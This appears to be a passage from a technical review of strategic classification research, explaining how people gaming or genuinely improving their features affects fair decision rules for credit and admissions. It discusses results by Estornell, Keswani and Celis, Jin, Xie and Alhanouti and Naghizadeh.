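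Whether manipulation reverses the fairness gain depends largely on how the fair classifier closes the gap between groups. It can accept more people from the disadvantaged group, or it can reject more from the advantaged group, which Estornell and colleagues call selectivity. In one test on income data, the fair classifier lowered the acceptance rate from 63% to 42% for men and from 45% to 39% for women, and manipulation made it less fair than the ordinary classifier. In a test on law students, the fair classifier raised the acceptance rate of non-white students from 35% to 51% and left that of white students almost unchanged. It stayed fairer than the ordinary classifier over a broad range of manipulation budgets, meaning the most people will spend on changing their features.

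The proof for a single score shows why selectivity is a problem. Suppose the ordinary rule uses the most accurate pass mark, 60, the fair rule uses 70, and everyone can add up to 10 points by cheating. The fair rule then admits exactly the people the ordinary rule would have admitted had nobody cheated, so it has that rule's original gap. The ordinary rule now admits the people a mark of 50 would without cheating, and the gap may already be smaller there. As cheating budgets grow, the ordinary rule also starts admitting everyone before the fair rule does, and a rule that admits everyone has no gap.

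Estornell and colleagues prove that if a fair classifier is more selective, a reversal always occurs at some budget. That budget may be unrealistic, and the proof counts a tie as a reversal. Still, reversals were common but not universal in their experiments on five standard datasets. For equal acceptance rates, they show that the fair classifier is more selective only when the weight on fairness is positive but below a cut-off, and some populations have no such cut-off. A classifier that puts a small weight on fairness can therefore be more vulnerable to a reversal than one that puts a large weight on it.

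Equal acceptance rates also don't guarantee that rejected people in different groups face equal costs. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, measure each group's average cost of changing features enough to be accepted. If each point costs one unit and acceptance rates are equal, the difference between groups is the share rejected times the difference in how far, on average, rejected people fall below their group's cutoff. Those distances can still differ under a fairness rule that fixes only the share rejected.

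Keswani and Celis tried every pair of whole-number pass marks from 1 to 100 for white and African-American borrowers in the credit data. Among pairs with nearly equal acceptance rates, the cost difference ranged from 12 points in favour of African-American borrowers to 30 points against them. Some of these pairs include pass marks no lender would choose. Their test on income data is closer to practice because it uses classifiers trained for accuracy. In that test, equalising acceptance rates reduced the cost difference between Black and white people from 2.23 to 1.12. A constraint aimed directly at costs reduced it to 0.04, but accuracy fell from 84% to 82% and Black people's acceptance rate rose to 24 percentage points above white people's. The costs in this test are also assumptions, which Keswani and Celis set twice as high for Black people.

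They also judge manipulation differently from Zhang and colleagues. They focus mainly on people who use it to get around a wrong decision, such as activists who reword harmless posts that a moderation filter keeps suppressing. They think making manipulation easier for a disadvantaged group can be a step towards fairness, but acknowledge that it may also increase gaming.

A decision maker might consider keeping a fairness rule secret so that people can't exploit it. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) describes a dilemma in which publishing the rule lets the advantaged group exploit it and widen the gap, while hiding it leads to the rejection of qualified people. The argument against publishing relies on Estornell and colleagues' reversal result, but the paper's lemma omits the condition that the fair classifier be more selective. Estornell and colleagues found no reversal in their experiments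 when a rule worked by accepting more of the disadvantaged group, so the case for secrecy is weaker for such rules.

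## What changes when people can genuinely improve?

Zhang and colleagues assume in their 2022 model that nothing people do changes whether they are qualified, so a pass mark affects only who cheats and who gets in. If students can also study, the mark affects how many are qualified, and a college may want to consider that when choosing it. Three other models, each by at least one of the same five authors, allow people to improve.

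### Telling improvement from gaming

Improvement is effort that raises a person's true qualification as well as their observable features, while gaming changes only the features. The same act can be either. A student who drills past exam papers may learn the subject, or may learn only what examiners tend to ask. A borrower who pays down a credit card may become more likely to repay the next loan, or may just get a better score. Past records can't show which, because borrowers with low balances may repay more often only because careful people keep low balances. In that case, lowering a balance to raise the score doesn't make a borrower more likely to repay.

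In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) prove that any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement has to solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. Accurate prediction isn't enough, because a feature can predict qualification well without causing it. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) address this problem in a linear setting by letting the decision maker try different rules and observe how people's outcomes change. The three models below mostly avoid the problem by assuming that the decision maker already knows which actions count as improvement and how well they work.

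### Paying people to study instead of cheating

The five authors of the fairness paper published a companion paper in the same year. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems*, ask whether a decision maker can make improvement more attractive by paying part of its cost. Each person has hidden attributes, such as skill, and visible features, such as a test score. In the simplest case there is one attribute, x, and a unit of either action adds one point to the score:

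attribute afterwards = x + improvement

score = x + improvement + gaming

As in the older models of strategic classification, a bigger change takes more effort, so only people close enough to the pass mark respond. They stop exactly at the mark because going further would gain them nothing. Since the decision maker sees only the score, they also choose only the action that adds the most points per unit of effort.

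Suppose the pass mark is 10, acceptance is worth 1 unit of effort, and each extra point takes 0.5 units through gaming or 0.8 through improvement. A student whose true level is 9 will gain the missing point by gaming, which takes 0.5 units. A student at 8 would need 1 unit, so gaming is only just worthwhile, and students below 8 do nothing. Moving the mark would not make anyone study, because gaming raises the score just as much with less effort. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that if some combination of gaming actions can always replace improvement with less effort, no decision rule can encourage improvement.

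A subsidy of 0.3 per point lowers the cost of studying to 0.5. The two actions now tie, and in the model people choose to improve when there is a tie, so everyone between 8 and 10 studies. The college accepts the same people as before, but more of them are qualified.

The college gains only if studying raises a student's chance of being qualified by enough to justify the cost. Suppose that chance is 25% at a true level of 8, 40% at 9 and 80% at 10, and that a correct decision is worth 1 to the college. Getting the student at 9 to study is worth 0.4 and costs 0.3. Getting the student at 8 to study is worth 0.55 and costs 0.6, so the college would rather let that student cheat, which it can do by capping the subsidy per person. Finding the best subsidy is computationally hard in general, but Jin and colleagues give fast methods for cases like this one, where the chance of being qualified rises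 faster closer to the mark.

The scheme proposed by Liu and co-authors requires a way to make improvement cheaper, for example through low-cost tutoring, because a bonus for high scores would reward cheating as well as studying.

Subsidies can also make groups less equal. The decision rule in this model must be the same for everyone, but subsidies may differ by group. If two groups have the same attributes but one faces higher costs, a self-interested decision maker chooses subsidies that widen the gap in how much the groups improve. Members of the higher-cost group need a larger subsidy per point, and fewer of them are close enough to the mark to respond.

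A third party such as a government could pay the subsidies instead and charge the decision maker for its better decisions, as long as the charge covers the subsidies and doesn't leave the decision maker worse off. In the example, subsidising both students costs 0.9 and is worth 0.95 to the college, so a government could get both to study, while the college would pay for only one. A government that wants the most improvement spends the surplus on the low-cost group, which leaves the gaps at least as wide as under the college's own subsidy. If it wants small gaps, it spends the surplus on the high-cost group and can leave the groups closer than they would be with no subsidy. It can close the gaps if the low-cost group brings in enough, which is easier when the high-cost group is a small minority. The scheme works only if nobody can pose as a member of the group with the better subsidy.

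Jin and colleagues tested subsidies for improvement on the credit-score data, with scores running from 0 to 1. They split white borrowers into two artificial subgroups and assumed that, per unit of score, gaming cost 4 and improvement cost 8 for the larger subgroup, against 5 and 10 for the smaller one. To get people to improve, the lender therefore had to cover the difference, which was 4 per unit for the larger subgroup and 5 for the smaller. The lender's subsidy widened the gap in improvement and the equal-opportunity gap. A subsidy from a third party that cared about fairness greatly reduced the gaps, in some cases to zero, and produced more improvement than the lender's did.

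### When studying can fail and the college can catch cheats

In the subsidy model, studying always raises a student's true level and nobody catches cheats. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, by Tian Xie, Zhiqun Zuo, Khalili and Zhang, drops both assumptions. It returns to the 2022 idea that people imitate qualified people and can't foresee their scores, but in its model every unqualified person either cheats or tries to improve.

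The decision maker detects cheating with probability ε and rejects the applicant. An attempt to improve succeeds with probability q. The person then becomes qualified and scores like other qualified people. After a failed attempt, the person stays unqualified but tends to score somewhat better than before. If C_M is the cost of cheating and C_I the cost of improving, a person cheats when

(1 − q)[F(θ | failed) − F(θ | qualified)] − ε[1 − F(θ | qualified)] ≥ C_M − C_I

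The first term is what cheating gains over an attempt to improve, which may fail. The second is the risk of detection.

In the 2022 model, cheating always peaks at an intermediate mark. In this model, it does so only when q + ε is below 1. Otherwise, the share of people who cheat rises steadily with the mark. When the mark is very low, almost everyone passes anyway, and cheating only adds the risk of detection. When it is very high, neither cheating nor improving gets many people in, so people choose whichever is easier.

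When people can improve, a decision maker with foresight sets a lower mark than one without it if at least half of unqualified people would choose improvement at some mark and improvement succeeds often enough. This can happen even in a group where most people are unqualified, whereas in the 2022 model foresight raises the mark for such a group.

The decision maker can go further and give successful improvement extra weight when choosing the mark, which lowers it again. Extra weight on the losses from failed attempts raises the mark if most of the group is unqualified. Xie and colleagues use these weights to work out when discouraging manipulation also promotes fairness:

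- If a lower mark reduces cheating in both groups, the decision maker can lower both marks and lower the disadvantaged group's further. This requires q + ε to be at least 1, or each group's mark to be below its peak of cheating.
- If a higher mark reduces cheating in both groups and most people in both are unqualified, it can raise both marks and raise the advantaged group's further. The groups become more equal, but more qualified people in both face rejection.

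Their theorem also lists a mixed case, in which the advantaged group's mark falls and the disadvantaged group's rises. That would widen the gap unless foresight had already reversed the gap, so the theorem seems to have the two groups swapped. Outside the listed cases, the two aims are not guaranteed to be compatible.

They tested this on the credit-score data, assuming that 30% of attempts to improve succeed and that the lender catches half of all cheats. The table compares white and African-American borrowers.

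| Lender's policy | Cheating, white | Cheating, African-American | Equal-opportunity gap | Profit, white | Profit, African-American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No foresight | 33.1% | 51.3% | 0.136 | 0.698 | 0.171 |
| Foresight | 21.1% | 27.8% | 0.055 | 0.704 | 0.203 |
| Foresight, extra weight on improvement | 14.0% | 15.5% | 0.028 | 0.701 | 0.189 |

In the 2022 paper, a lender with foresight raised the mark for African-American borrowers, which widened the gap between these two groups. Here, a lender with foresight lowers both marks, because more borrowers then choose to improve.

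The assumptions favour this outcome, because on average cheating costs as much as improving, and nobody can choose to do nothing. A real lender would also have to estimate q, ε and the costs, and Xie and colleagues propose doing so through controlled experiments on a trial population. Extra weight on improvement still worked when they added random errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 to the lender's estimate of q or ε.

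### When qualified people can respond too

A qualified student can have a low score and may cheat or study to raise it. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Sura Alhanouti and Parinaz Naghizadeh let everyone, qualified or not, cheat, improve or do nothing. People know their scores, and cheating and improving each add a random boost at a fixed cost. Improvement costs more than cheating but tends to add more. Improvement always makes an unqualified person qualified, even if the new score is still too low.

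People above the mark do nothing. What people below it do depends on the cost of improvement:

| Cost of improving | Behaviour, from furthest below the mark to just below it |
|---|---|
| Low | Nothing, then improve, then cheat |
| Moderate | Nothing, then cheat, then improve, then cheat |
| High | Nothing, then cheat |

People just below the cutoff cheat because even a small boost will get them over it. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, cheating takes 0.2 in effort, and improving takes 0.3 and is certain to work. Improving is then the better choice only if cheating would fail more than 10% of the time. When improving takes moderate effort, some people are too far below the cutoff for it to be worthwhile, but will still gamble on cheating, which takes less effort.

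Proposition 8 compares firms with and without foresight when improvement is easy or hard, leaving out the moderate case. The firm with foresight sets a higher mark, so fewer unqualified people and more qualified people get in by cheating. If improvement is easy, more people of both kinds also get in by improving. The firm doesn't mind when qualified people cheat, because it wants to accept them anyway. But some of them now spend effort on cheating when the lower mark would have let them in without it.

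By contrast, a decision maker with foresight in the 2022 model lowers the mark for a majority-qualified group, because a higher mark can't separate cheaters from qualified people. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, unqualified people usually have lower scores, and cheating can raise a score only by a limited amount. A higher mark is therefore out of reach for many of them, while qualified people just below it can still get in by cheating or studying.

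Proposition 8 also assumes that the scores of qualified and unqualified people overlap little. Every qualified person must score above the average unqualified person, and every unqualified person must score below the average qualified person. When Alhanouti and Naghizadeh allow more overlap, some of the results reverse. In a majority-unqualified group, foresight can reduce improvement among the unqualified, because the mark becomes too high for many of them to reach. In a majority-qualified group, foresight can increase cheating among the unqualified.

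Their simulations with credit scores set the cost of cheating at 0.2 and the cost of improving at 0.3 for every group. Foresight increases improvement among unqualified borrowers. It also reduces their cheating, except when fewer than about a quarter of the group is qualified, where cheating rises slightly. The findings on the mark are harder to reconcile. In simulations that vary the share of qualified borrowers, foresight lowers the mark for groups in which most borrowers are unqualified, contrary to Proposition 8. With the groups' actual repayment rates, it raises the mark for all four, including African-American borrowers, the only group in which most are unqualified.

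In the simulation with all four groups, a lender with foresight gets so many people to improve that nearly everyone becomes qualified. It then accepts nearly everyone, so it can satisfy either fairness rule with little change to its cutoffs.

This result depends on very large boosts. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite evidence that improvement, such as repaying on time, raises a credit score by 45 to 85 points, while gaming, such as paying to be added to someone else's credit account, raises it by 7 to 45. In the simulation, these become boosts of 0.45 to 0.85 and 0.07 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. But US credit scores usually run from 300 to 850, so 85 points is about 15% of the range, while the simulation treats it as 85%. With the simulated boosts, improvement is worthwhile even for unqualified borrowers about 0.7 below the mark, so when the mark is 0.5 or 0.6, it is worthwhile for everyone.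 Only those within about 0.12 of the mark would rather cheat.

### What a fairness rule does to effort

Corollary 9 covers the usual case, in which a fairness rule lowers the disadvantaged group's mark and raises the advantaged group's. Improvement then falls in the disadvantaged group and rises in the advantaged one, while cheating by unqualified people does the reverse. A lower mark lets some unqualified people in without any effort and brings others close enough that cheating is the easier way in. Less effort can hurt unqualified members of the disadvantaged group, because fewer of them become qualified, but it doesn't hurt qualified members, who get in without it.

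In the credit-score simulations, when the lender lacked foresight, both fairness rules left fewer African-American borrowers qualified than no rule did. When the lender had foresight, more of these borrowers ended up qualified than when it didn't, with or without a fairness rule.

A lender that doesn't anticipate how people will respond also fails to achieve the equality it aims for. Cheating can't disrupt equal opportunity in the 2022 model. In this model, however, qualified people may cheat and unqualified people may become qualified, so acceptance rates that were equal among the originally qualified can differ after people respond.

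Fairness costs the lender more when the cost of improving is too high for anyone to choose it. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh simulated this case by setting the cost of improving at 0.9 and the cost of cheating at 0.1. Even when the lender anticipated how borrowers would respond, it had to lower the approval mark substantially for African-American borrowers and raise it for white borrowers. Its profit fell, and more unqualified African-American borrowers got loans by cheating.
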